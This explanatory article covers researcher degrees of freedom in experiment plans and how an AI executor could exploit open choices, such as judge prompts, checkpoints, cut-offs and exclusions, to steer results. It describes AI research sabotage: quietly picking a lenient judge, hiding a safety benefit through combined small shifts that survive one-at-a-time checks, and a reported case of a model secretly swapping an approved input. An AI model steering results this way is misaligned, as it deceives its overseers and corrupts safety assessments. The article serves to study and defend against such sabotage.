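# Open choices in experiment plans and how an AI executor could use them to steer results

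## What an experiment plan fixes and what it leaves to the executor

An experiment plan is a written description of an experiment's question, data, procedure and analysis, which the planner completes before the work starts. The executor carries out the plan, and may be an assistant, another laboratory or, increasingly, an AI system. No plan settles every detail, so the executor still has to decide things like which data to throw out, how to grade an unclear answer or when to repeat a measurement. These decisions can change the result, so an executor could follow the plan exactly and still steer the result toward the one it prefers.

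Plans for AI executors look much like plans for people. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planning component that outputs a research question, a falsifiable hypothesis, a method, a dataset, metrics, baselines (other methods to compare against) and ablations (repeat runs with one part of the method removed). Some systems write more detailed plans. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that produced 166 machine-learning papers without human intervention during the run. Its planning agent turns each proposal into an "experiment contract", a machine-readable list of experiments with ordered steps under each, and another agent works through the list one item at a time.

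### Why people hand plans to AI systems

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes how a researcher hands experiments over to an AI agent in practice. The researcher brings an idea and outlines goals, metrics, constraints and approaches that have already failed. The agent asks clarifying questions and writes a detailed plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent runs the experiments by itself, and the researcher only steers and audits. The longest session ran for over 20 hours.

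Plans are appealing partly because they are short. A researcher can read one in minutes and object before any computer time is wasted. The full record of a 20-hour session consists of code, logs, intermediate results and abandoned attempts, and reading it closely would use much of the time that delegation saved.

The pressure to delegate is even stronger in AI safety. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) start from a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, which is to let AI agents do a growing share of the safety research. They expect agents to produce so much research that human reviewers may feel pushed to check it quickly. They also point out that seemingly clear-cut work involves many judgement calls. For example, an agent that probes another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the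 test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent ran measurements on a real instrument to search for the chemical that best turns a starting material into a dye. Instead of signing off on every step, a human expert gave a single approval covering the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the list of samples the agent could measure. The agent chose the order of measurement and which samples to measure again. It also flagged measurements that looked faulty, and one that it flagged as a poor draw was left out of the final comparison. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. Chemists confirmed the agent's judgements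 about failed samples, and a conventional scripted analysis gave the same ranking. However, deciding which samples have failed could change a ranking, and the approved limits did not cover that decision.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists described the general problem long before AI agents ran experiments. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the choices that a researcher could reasonably make in more than one way when collecting, processing, analysing and reporting data "researcher degrees of freedom". These include whether to collect more data, whether to exclude some observations, and which conditions to combine or compare. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely make all these decisions beforehand, and that doing so is sometimes impractical.

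Psychologists who measure reaction times usually discard responses that are too fast or too slow to be genuine. Simmons and colleagues looked at roughly 30 articles from one journal and found that some set the minimum at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds and the maximum anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000, while others used percentages or standard deviations. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend any of them.

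An open choice is a researcher degree of freedom that a plan leaves the executor to settle. A plan that only calls for removing "implausible" responses leaves the cut-off open, whereas one that names a cut-off of 200 milliseconds settles it. Experiments on AI models add many choices of their own. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) lists the model, the prompt wording, the randomness settings, and the rules for retrying failed queries and extracting answers from text. Vaccaro notes that many of these choices leave no visible trace in the published work.

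Describing the harm an open choice can do requires four statistical terms. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if no real effect existed and the analysis would have been the same whatever the data. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. A false positive is a finding of an effect that does not exist, and a false negative is a failure to find an effect that does exist.

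Simmons and colleagues used simulations to show how quickly a few open choices inflate the rate of false positives. They were worried about researchers who want something to publish. An AI executor could instead prefer a false negative when the experiment tests whether a model is dangerous, because that result would be reassuring.

### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem arises without any intent to cheat, and even when the researcher runs a single analysis rather than trying many and reporting the best. The garden is the set of analyses that the researcher could have run had the data looked different.

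They distinguish four procedures. Here *y* is the data, *T* is the test and φ is the set of choices behind the test, such as exclusions, codings and control variables.

- **One possible test, *T*(*y*).** There is nothing to choose.
- **Choices fixed beforehand, *T*(*y*; φ).** Many tests were possible, but the researcher picked one before seeing the data.
- **Choices that depend on the data, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)).** The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
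- **Fishing, *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)).** The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think most researchers let their choices depend on the data. When critics point this out, the researchers take it as an accusation of fishing and reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. They wrongly take this to show that they fixed their choices beforehand.

Their example is an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. The predicted pattern would fit the theory if it appeared only among men, who might be more ideological, or only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researchers would also have to decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party identification into two parties, and what to do with independents. Each decision would look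 like common sense given the data.

Choosing which group to test after looking at the data spoils the p-value. Suppose there is no real effect, and a researcher glances at equally large groups of men and women, then runs one test, at the usual 5% threshold, on the group with the bigger difference. The bigger of two independent differences passes the threshold whenever either of them would, so the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. That is nearly double the 5% threshold, though the researcher has done nothing that feels like cheating. A p-value describes what would happen over many repetitions of a study, and in some of them this researcher would have tested the other group.

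The paper's real examples are harder to dismiss as contrived. Two studies of the menstrual cycle appeared in the same psychology journal in 2013. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Both found significant results, and either team could have cited earlier literature to support the other's rule. Gelman and Loken write that, from inside such a study, "whatever route you take seems predetermined".

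"The Garden of Forking Paths" considers two replies that researchers might make. The first is that they would have done the same analysis whatever the data, and the paper asks why, in that case, nobody registered it in advance. The second is that a paper should report what the data turned out to contain, even if different data would have led to a different analysis. The paper partly supports this, but argues that a researcher who takes this line has to give up the p-value as evidence. It also accepts that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. The same limit ought to apply to an executor with bad intentions, who has most room to steer results where the effect is small and the data are noisy.

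### Three executors that all follow the plan

Gelman and Loken wrote about honest people, but an AI executor's honesty is one of the things in question. It therefore helps to compare three kinds of executor.

An honest executor makes some arbitrary choices because the plan leaves them open. For example, a plan might call for removing implausible reaction times without giving a cutoff, and the executor might choose 200 milliseconds because that figure is common. If it chooses before looking at the data, the p-value remains valid, although outsiders have to trust the executor about the timing. Over many experiments, the errors from such choices should fall in both directions.

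A biased executor chooses what seems right to it, but that judgment depends on where the result is heading. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same survey data and opposite beliefs about immigration. Two agents reached nearly identical estimates linking immigration to slightly lower support for the welfare state. The agent with the anti-immigration belief accepted this as a finding, while the one with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and added controls to remove them. Either choice is defensible on its own. Simmons and colleagues describe the same behavior in humans as a "self-serving interpretation of ambiguity" that involves no willingness to deceive. Such errors push results in the same direction each time, so they do not cancel out over many experiments.

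An executor that wants to sabotage an experiment can settle the plan's open choices by checking which option gives the result it prefers, then hide that reason. For example, an AI system might have to test its own successor for dishonesty under a plan that calls for an LLM judge (a language model that grades the answers) but doesn't specify the judge's instructions. The executor drafts two reasonable sets of instructions, tries both on a handful of answers, keeps the set that counts fewer lies, and reports that it used an LLM judge as planned. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, a 2026 risk taxonomy, classes this kind of conduct as research sabotage. Its warning signs include small systematic biases in data analysis and selective emphasis on favourable results in a report that technically contains all the data.

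All three executors are plan-compliant, meaning that their work is consistent with every instruction in the plan, whatever the purpose behind the choices it leaves open. They differ in steering, which means making open choices according to the result the executor expects them to give. The honest executor does not steer, while the biased one may steer without any aim to mislead. Sabotage also requires deliberate, concealed action by the executor to make the work mislead the people it is for.

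An executor's motive is hard to infer from its log. A saboteur that can predict which judge will be lenient doesn't need to try both, so its log will show one sensible choice and one run, just as an honest executor's would. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately set sabotage aside and argue that unnoticed systematic errors alone could produce badly misleading safety assessments. The evidence on whether current models sabotage research is mixed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for instance, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no case of it among four models from 2025.

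### Sabotage that breaks the plan

An executor can also sabotage an experiment by departing from the plan. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which a model secretly swapped an approved input for one that did nothing. The model admitted the swap when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved package. The question exposed the swap because there was an approved package to compare the run against.

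In the milder departures that Tang and colleagues list, an agent may add experiments that nobody requested, change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. They warn that these are hard to detect afterwards when the same agent does the work and reports on it. FARS therefore has a separate agent check each experiment's planned method against the proposal, while ordinary software checks that the outputs are complete. In the chemistry laboratory, software blocked a measurement that the agent requested before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act.

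Such checks depend on the plan staying fixed. About 20 minutes after approving the chemistry campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign's record, outside the approval process. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their system. An auditor who compares the work with the plan needs to know which version of the plan to use and who changed it.

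Even a perfect comparison of the plan with the executed experiment would miss a saboteur who chose a lenient judge, because the plan called for an LLM judge and the executor used one. Disclosure does not solve this either. Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors report all their measures, conditions and exclusions, but they assumed that most researchers strive for honesty and conceded that the remedy "will not help in the unusual case of willful deception".

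### Closing choices and auditing them

One defence is to close the open choices before the experiment runs. The standard way to do this is preregistration, which means recording a dated plan before the results are known so that later changes can be seen. Vaccaro describes researchers publicly committing to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Such a commitment leaves less room to justify a choice after the fact, and a detailed one leaves the executor no choice to make, but even a detailed plan covers only the choices that somebody thought of.

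The other defence is to audit the choices by measuring how much they affect the result. A specification is one complete set of answers to the open choices, and it produces one result. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the reasonable specifications, or a sample of them, and report every result they get. A specification curve plots those results in order of size and shows the choices behind each one underneath. If the executor's result is at the far end of the range, readers have reason to be suspicious, even if they can't prove a motive. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which specifications are reasonable.

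Preregistration and multiverse analysis can be used together. Vaccaro suggests that researchers preregister the multiverse, naming the models, prompt variants and settings they will run and the rule for combining the results. An executor under such a plan would have to report the result of every listed combination, including results that went against its preference.

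## Which choices plans leave open

In *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) list 34 open choices, which they call researcher degrees of freedom: two in forming the hypothesis, seven in design, four in data collection, 15 in analysis and six in reporting. They drew the list from research that they had run, replicated, reanalysed or read, and they accept that it may be incomplete. Vaccaro lists 31 for experiments that use AI models as participants, about half of which concern the model, the software around it or the prompt. Neither list covers model training in any detail, and training adds several more choices.

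### Design and data

If a plan asks only whether a training method "affects" honesty, the executor can present a change in either direction as the predicted one. Wicherts and colleagues therefore include hypotheses without a direction in their list.

Design decisions create options for the analysis. An experiment with three conditions allows seven comparisons: one of all three conditions, three that use only two of them, and three that merge two and compare them with the third. If a plan calls for a model with no safety training, one with light training and one with heavy training, but doesn't name the main comparison, the executor can pick any of the seven.

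Measuring several outcomes also leaves a choice open. An experiment on deception might record false statements, omitted facts and whether the model confesses when questioned. Unless the plan names one of these as the primary outcome, the executor can choose whichever shows the result it prefers. If the plan does name one, replacing it with another breaks the plan. Medical researchers call this kind of replacement "outcome switching".

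A plan may describe the test questions only by topic, leaving the executor to write or select them. If some are duplicates, unrealistic or ambiguous, the executor has to decide whether to drop them. Vaccaro lists the choice of tasks, scenarios and the number of answers to collect in each condition.

A plan can also leave open the sample size and the rule for ending data collection. Researchers can then check the results as they come in and stop when they get the result they want, or run several small studies and present the best. The cost of recruiting participants discourages this in studies of people, but another run with an AI model may take seconds and cost pennies.

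### Training

When an experiment tests a training method, the executor has to train a model before evaluating it. Training software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and these copies can behave differently. An instruction to "evaluate the trained model" doesn't specify which checkpoint to use. The executor could reasonably choose the last one or the one with the lowest error on data it held back from training.

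The plan may not specify when to stop training. The executor could stop after a fixed number of steps, when the error levels off or when the budget runs out. If it runs the deception test during training and stops when the score looks good, it makes the same mistake as a psychologist who stops recruiting participants as soon as the result becomes significant.

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher picks before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Researchers usually try several values and keep the best. A plan that calls only for "tuning" leaves open which values to try, how many, and which score to compare them by. An executor that wanted a safety method to look useless could try two combinations of values for it and 50 for the method it is compared with, then truthfully report that it tuned both.

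A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. Runs that differ only in their seed can give different results, so it matters how many seeds the executor uses and whether it reports the average result or the best one. Some runs also break down partway through. Discarding these is often reasonable, but somebody has to decide what counts as a breakdown, as the agent in the chemistry laboratory decided which measurements were faulty.

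### Running the model

A product name doesn't identify which version of a model an experiment uses. Vaccaro contrasts "GPT-4" with "gpt-4-0125-preview", a specific version, and recommends also recording the date of access, because a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Researchers who download a model need to name the exact file and any compression they applied.

The executor also has to choose sampling settings. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At zero the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, while at higher settings its answers vary. Changing the temperature can affect what the model says and how often it refuses to answer. Limits on answer length, the number of turns and tool use can also affect results. According to Vaccaro, raising such limits can change an AI agent's strategy as well as its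 average score, so an executor could favour one condition by setting them higher for it.

Prompt wording is probably the hardest of these choices to specify, because small changes can have large effects and there is no standard wording. Researchers often revise a prompt after seeing the model's answers. This is a normal part of developing an experiment, but the final prompt may be the one that produced the expected pattern. The executor must also decide whether to put instructions in the system message (standing instructions that come before the conversation) or in the user's message, how to order them, and which worked examples to include.

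Some queries fail or return nothing, and the executor can send them again. A plan needs a rule for these retries, though it can usually be short. Without one, the executor could retry blank answers in one condition and count them as failures in the other.

### Grading

Software usually has to extract an answer from the model's text before anyone can score it, and some answers are garbled, cut short or refusals. Vaccaro mentions four ways to handle a refusal: exclude it, retry it, fill in an estimated value or give it its own category. If 50 out of 1,000 answers are unreadable, counting them all as deceptive rather than honest raises the measured rate of deception by five percentage points.

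An experiment that uses an LLM judge requires choosing the judge model, its version, its instructions and what to do when it refuses to grade or when two judges disagree. A plan that names the rating scale can still leave open how to use the ratings. Wicherts and colleagues observe that even with a standard questionnaire, researchers can drop items, weight them differently or reduce a five-point scale to two categories. Similarly, an executor that has a judge's scores from 1 to 10 still has to choose the cut-off above which an answer counts as deceptive.

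Psychologists try to keep the people who collect and code data from knowing which condition a participant is in. Wicherts and colleagues find it surprising that psychologists seldom take the same precaution with the analyst, who usually knows the hypothesis and benefits from confirming it. An AI executor may run the model, grade its answers and analyse the scores, and it can see which condition each answer came from unless the planner hides this.

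### Analysis and reporting

Analysis accounts for 15 of the 34 entries in the psychology list. The researcher has to decide how to handle missing data and outliers (extreme values), which statistical model to use, and which other variables to adjust for. The researcher can also choose between a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only, and a two-sided test. Some choices are obscure. Common statistics packages implement the same technique in slightly different ways, and one offers three ways to calculate a standard analysis of variance. Papers typically don't specify which of the three was used.

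Experiments on AI models also involve a choice of metric. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, while pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves many tasks only some of the time scores much higher on pass@k. The executor must also decide how to average over repeated runs and different tasks.

The executor can leave failed studies out of the report or present a chance discovery as a prediction. Vaccaro gives the example of a paper that reports results from GPT-4 without mentioning that the researchers also tested Claude and Gemini. Other decisions appear only in the analysis code, so a reader of the report may not know there was a choice.

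### How complete real plans are

Wicherts and colleagues propose that a preregistration should be specific, precise and exhaustive. A specific plan describes every step, a precise one allows only one interpretation of each step, and an exhaustive one rules out any additional steps. They recommend using the word "only", as in "we will test only Hypothesis A".

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, applied this standard to real plans on the OSF, a website where researchers register studies. They randomly sampled 53 preregistrations in an unstructured format, which gives little guidance, and 52 in a structured format with 26 questions and detailed instructions. Two coders scored each plan on 29 of the 34 choices, leaving out five that concern reporting and cannot be judged from a plan. A plan scored 0 if it did not restrict a choice,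 1 if it restricted it partly, 2 if it was specific and precise, and 3 if it also ruled out any deviation.

The median plan had an average score of 0.57 in the unstructured format and 0.81 in the structured one. The highest-scoring plan averaged 1.47. For some of the most relevant choices, the table gives the share of plans that left each one entirely open and the share of structured plans that settled it (a score of 2 or 3).

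| Choice | Unstructured: entirely open | Structured: entirely open | Structured: settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 81% | 29% | 6% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% | 23% |
| Scoring the main outcome | 57% | 44% | 10% |
| Whom to exclude | 45% | 15% | 35% |
| Statistical model | 38% | 2% | 33% |
| Estimation method and software | 96% | 90% | 4% |
| Handling data during collection | 96% | 96% | 0% |

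The overall averages are somewhat harsh because a few choices could only score 0 or 3, and plans got 0 unless they explicitly promised to do nothing else. This doesn't affect the percentages for missing data or outliers. The comparison between formats is less reliable because researchers chose their own format, and the structured one, which was part of a competition with $1,000 prizes, may have attracted more careful people. Even so, most structured plans mentioned missing data without fully specifying how to handle it. Coders agreed on how many hypotheses a plan contained in only 14% of cases.

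Clinical trials might be expected to do better, since guidelines require investigators to specify the main analysis in the protocol, the trial's plan. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (Kahan, Forbes and Cro, 2020) brings together two reviews of protocols. One, *Discrepancies in sample size calculations and data analyses reported in randomised trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2008), examined 70 Danish trials approved in 1994–5. The other, by Greenberg and colleagues (2018), examined 100 protocols that the medical database PubMed indexed in November 2016.

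In the Danish sample, 77% of protocols gave no method for missing data, and 47% did not explain how to analyse participants who departed from their assigned treatment. Of those that named a primary outcome, 20% gave no statistical test for it. The corresponding figures in the newer sample were 66%, 27% and 11%. These lower figures look like progress, although investigators who publish their protocols may be more careful than average. Another 17% of the newer protocols named a method for missing data but gave too little detail for anyone else to apply it, so about five in six left that choice at least partly open. Kahan and colleagues report that 19% of protocols let investigators choose the final statistical model by their own judgement after seeing the data.

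A plan that looks thorough can still leave many choices open. Kahan and colleagues discuss a protocol that specifies which participants to include, which groups to compare and what type of model to use. But that type of model has several versions, and the protocol doesn't specify which to use. Investigators are to keep certain variables if they are "significant or quasi-significant", though the second term isn't defined, and they may transform the outcome if the data seem to need it. The protocol doesn't mention missing data.

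Trials may be better planned than their protocols suggest. The details are often in a separate statistical analysis plan, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that publications contradicted details that the protocols did include. For example, one protocol counted missing outcomes as treatment failures, but the publication excluded them.

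Chan and colleagues' comparison also shows how investigators made choices that protocols had left open. Of 49 publications that described the handling of missing data, 38 used a method that the protocol had not specified. Only seven publications stated whether the subgroup analyses had been planned, and in four of those the investigators claimed to have planned analyses that were not in the protocol. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, a later review of randomised trials, found that in 9% of trials the original plan had not mentioned which participants to analyse, and the investigators decided this without explanation. In 8%, the plan had been incomplete on this point, and the investigators completed it without explanation. They may have had good reasons, but readers could not check them.

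Some plans leave open even the question the experiment is meant to answer, because they don't state the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. In a drug trial, the estimand might be the effect of prescribing the drug, or the effect if every patient takes it. *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 50 protocols published in October 2020. None explicitly stated the estimand for the primary outcome, and in 74% of trials readers could not work it out from the rest of the protocol.

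### A plan with seven open choices

Each choice a plan leaves open multiplies the number of specifications an executor can choose from. To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested whether AI models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 specifications. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between models or questions. A plan that fixed the model and the question would leave the executor only 54 specifications to choose from.

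An imaginary safety experiment tests whether a training method lowers a model's rate of deceptive answers. One arm uses the model with the training, and the other uses the same model without it. In each arm, the model answers 1,000 scenarios, and an LLM judge scores every readable answer for deception from 1 to 10. The experiment's plan leaves seven choices open and fixes everything else, including the judge's instructions and the statistical test.

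| Open choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Judge model | A small model; a large model from the developer of the tested model; a large model from another developer |
| Unreadable answers | Leave them out; count them as honest; count them as deceptive |
| Checkpoint | The last; the one with the lowest error on held-back data; the one with the best score on a test of general ability |
| Cut-off for deception | A score of 5 or more; a score of 7 or more |
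| Temperature | 0; 1 |
| Prompt template | The scenario alone; the scenario after a sentence giving the model a role |
| Ambiguous scenarios | Keep them; exclude them |

A competent researcher could defend any of these options. Three choices have three options and four have two, so there are 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 possible specifications. The executor applies each choice to both arms, except the checkpoint, which concerns only the newly trained model. Using different judges or cut-offs for the two arms would allow far more combinations, but few reviewers would accept such a comparison.

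Two of the choices affect what the deception rate measures as well as how it is measured. Excluding ambiguous scenarios changes which situations the rate describes, and leaving out unreadable answers makes it a rate among readable answers only. A planner who had defined the rate exactly might have settled both choices.

The choices also differ in how much work it takes to try the alternatives. Checkpoint, temperature and prompt template determine what the trained model writes, so the executor would need 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sets of answers from it to cover every combination. The other four choices affect only how the executor scores those answers, and they allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 results from the same text. An executor that has already collected and graded one set of answers from each arm could get all 36 results by running only the other two judges on the same answers.

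## How open choices can be combined to change a result

Suppose that, averaged over all 432 specifications of the imaginary safety experiment, the deception rate is 30% without the training and 24% with it, a difference of 6 percentage points. With 1,000 answers in each arm, the standard error of the difference (the typical amount it would vary by chance between repetitions of the experiment) is about 2 points. A difference is significant at the usual threshold if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. This one is about three, so the training appears to work. An executor trying to make the training look useless has to remove about 3 of the 6 points, which it can do by combining choices that each reduce the difference by only 1 point.

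### How small shifts add up

In a simple model, a plan leaves *k* choices open, each choice shifts the estimate up or down by δ, and the shifts add. An executor that picks options arbitrarily is in effect tossing a coin for each choice, so many of the shifts cancel. Each shift has a variance of δ², so *k* independent shifts have a total variance of *k*δ². The typical size of the total shift is the standard deviation, δ√*k*. If an executor always picks the option that lowers the estimate, no shifts cancel and the estimate falls by *k*δ.

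With *k* open choices, steering thus moves the result √*k* times as far as arbitrary choice typically does, or twice as far with four choices and ten times as far with 100.

This example assumes that each two-option choice in the safety experiment shifts the difference by −1 or +1 point, and each three-option choice by −1, 0 or +1. If the executor picks at random, the shift has a variance of 1 for each two-option choice and 2/3 for each three-option choice. The total variance is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 6, so the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.4 points. An executor that picks every option to push the difference in the same direction can shift it by 7 points, enough to make the training look slightly harmful.

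| Total shift | Reported difference | Specifications | Significant benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −1 | 1 | No |
| −6 | 0 | 3 | No |
| −5 | 1 | 10 | No |
| −4 | 2 | 19 | No |
| −3 | 3 | 36 | No |
| −2 | 4 | 49 | Barely |
| −1 | 5 | 65 | Yes |
| 0 | 6 | 66 | Yes |
| +1 to +7 | 7 to 13 | 183 | Yes |

A shift of −3 is enough to make the result non-significant, and 69 of the 432 specifications (16%) shift it at least that far. An honest executor choosing at random would therefore miss the benefit about one time in six. A steering executor could hide it every time by controlling all seven choices. Controlling just the four that affect only how it scores the answers would lower the difference by 4 points, making the result non-significant under 10 of the 12 combinations of the other three.

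Reviewers often test a result by changing one choice at a time, and a fully steered result would look robust under that test. Changing any one choice raises the reported difference from −1 to at most 1, and changing any two raises it to at most 3. A reviewer would have to change three choices together to find a significant benefit.

More data would only partly protect the result. Ten times as many answers would cut the standard error to about 0.6 points, and only 14 specifications (3%) would then give a non-significant result. An honest executor would rarely choose one of those by accident, but a steering executor could still choose one deliberately. Averaging over 100 such experiments would shrink the errors from arbitrary choices to about 0.24 points, but full steering would still shift the average by 7 points. A larger true effect gives better protection. If the training lowered deception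 by 12 points, full steering would still leave a significant benefit of 5 points.

### What the arithmetic assumes

In practice, the shifts from different choices can multiply or interact instead of simply adding. If a lenient judge missed a third of the lies in both arms, rates of 30% and 24% would become 20% and 16%, shrinking the difference from 6 points to 4. If a stricter cut-off then removed a third of the remaining lies, the rates would be 13.3% and 10.7%, and the difference would no longer be significant. Choices like these scale the difference down, so they can hide a benefit but can't turn it into a harm. Other choices interact, so a cut-off might matter a lot with one judge and hardly at all with another.

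The model also gives every choice the same maximum effect. When the effects differ, the spread from arbitrary two-option choices is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the steered shift is the sum of their sizes. If one choice moves the result by 6 points and six others move it by 0.2 each, the spread is about 6.0 points and the steered shift is 7.2. Steering then moves the result little further than arbitrary choices could by chance, and closing the largest choice removes most of the possible shift. The gap between the steered shift and the spread is widest when many choices have similar effects.

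An honest executor's choices may not be random either. If every laboratory uses the same lenient judge because it is cheap, their unintentional errors will all be in the same direction, and averaging the results won't remove them.

Finally, the arithmetic leaves out sampling noise. It treats each shift as a stable effect of the choice, but some of the difference between two specifications comes from chance in the answers the model happened to give. An executor that compares specifications on the same data can exploit this variation too, so it can find a striking result even where no choice has a real effect.

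### Trying specifications or predicting their effects

An executor can steer a result by trying several specifications and keeping the one it prefers, or by predicting how a choice will affect the result and making that choice once.

An executor can search by trial only if it sees results before it settles the choices and can leave the other attempts out of its report. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues described searching this way as common and accepted practice among researchers. An executor in the safety experiment that ran ten randomly chosen specifications would have a better than 80% chance of finding at least one with a non-significant result. If the shifts really did add together, it could find the best of all 432 specifications in 11 runs, by starting with any one and trying each alternative option once. Most of those runs would only rescore existing answers, but they would still leave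 traces in a complete log. An executor that couldn't tell which arm an answer came from would also have trouble knowing which specification to keep.

An executor with enough knowledge can predict how a choice will affect the results without seeing them. It might know from earlier experiments that one judge misses subtle lies, or that a role-playing prompt makes trained and untrained models behave more alike. It can then choose the judge or prompt before any data exist, so hiding which arm each answer came from doesn't prevent it from steering the result.

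Even weak predictions let the executor steer the result when a plan leaves enough choices open. If the executor picks the helpful direction with probability *q* and the opposite direction otherwise, its average total shift is *k*δ(2*q* − 1). With seven choices worth 1 point each and predictions that are right three times in four, the average shift is 3.5 points, enough to hide the benefit in the safety experiment. At *q* = 0.5 the executor is guessing and the average shift is zero, but at any higher accuracy the shift grows in proportion to *k*.

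### Finding an effect that does not exist

Searching by trial can produce an effect from pure noise. When no effect exists, a test with a threshold of α avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. *n* independent tests all avoid one with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. At the 5% threshold, two tests give the 9.75% chance in the earlier example of men and women, five give 23%, 14 give 51% and 60 give 95%. If the executor needs the effect to point in a particular direction, each two-sided test has only a 2.5% chance of producing it, so the executor needs 28 tests for a better than even chance.

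Specifications that share data aren't independent, so each additional one usually adds less than the formula implies. Simmons and colleagues measured the combined effect by simulating 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect for each scenario, usually with 20 observations in each of two conditions. They counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level.

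| What the simulated researcher could choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Whether to add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Whether to adjust for gender or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Any two of three conditions, or a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
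| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Together, these choices produce about the same chance of a false positive as running 18 independent tests, though none looks serious alone. A stricter threshold of 1% reduces the combined rate to 21.5%, still more than 20 times the nominal rate. The rate also depends on how often the researcher tests the data. One who starts with 10 observations per condition and tests again after each additional one, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time from that choice alone.

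Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that such freedom can lead to an impossible conclusion, that listening to a song makes people younger, even with real participants and a legitimate statistical method. They asked 20 undergraduates to listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then recorded the students' birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjusting for the father's age, they found that the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the instrumental track, with a p-value of 0.040.

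### Steering toward "no effect"

Hiding a real effect can be easier than inventing one, because anything that makes the measurement less accurate tends to help hide it. If a judge mislabels a quarter of all answers at random, the rates of 30% and 24% become 40% and 37%. The difference falls to 3 points and is no longer significant. The executor can predict this just by knowing that the judge is unreliable, even if it doesn't know which arm is more deceptive.

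A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. With a reported difference of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7, so it still includes the original 6. With full steering, however, the interval runs from about −5 to 3, which appears to rule out a benefit of 6 points.

Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argue that this has happened in psychology. They call the motivated pursuit of null results "null hacking", and point out that researchers who repeat a famous study get more attention if the replication fails. Their example is a finding that people were more likely to vote after a survey asked them about "being a voter" rather than about "voting". A sceptical team repeated the experiment with 3,078 people before four American elections in 2015, tried numerous statistical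 models and reported no evidence of an effect.

All of that team's models adjusted for 120 variables, including participants' voting records from 15 earlier elections and interactions between each variable and the state participants lived in. Many of the variables overlapped so heavily that the software discarded 25. Adjusting for many overlapping variables can make an estimate depend on a small number of participants. Bryan and colleagues ran 1,200 specifications on the same data, including ones that reflected the sceptics' choices, and 42% showed a significant increase in turnout. When they kept only people surveyed one or two days before the election, 216 of 218 specifications showed a significant increase. The two exceptions used the sceptics' exact set of variables.

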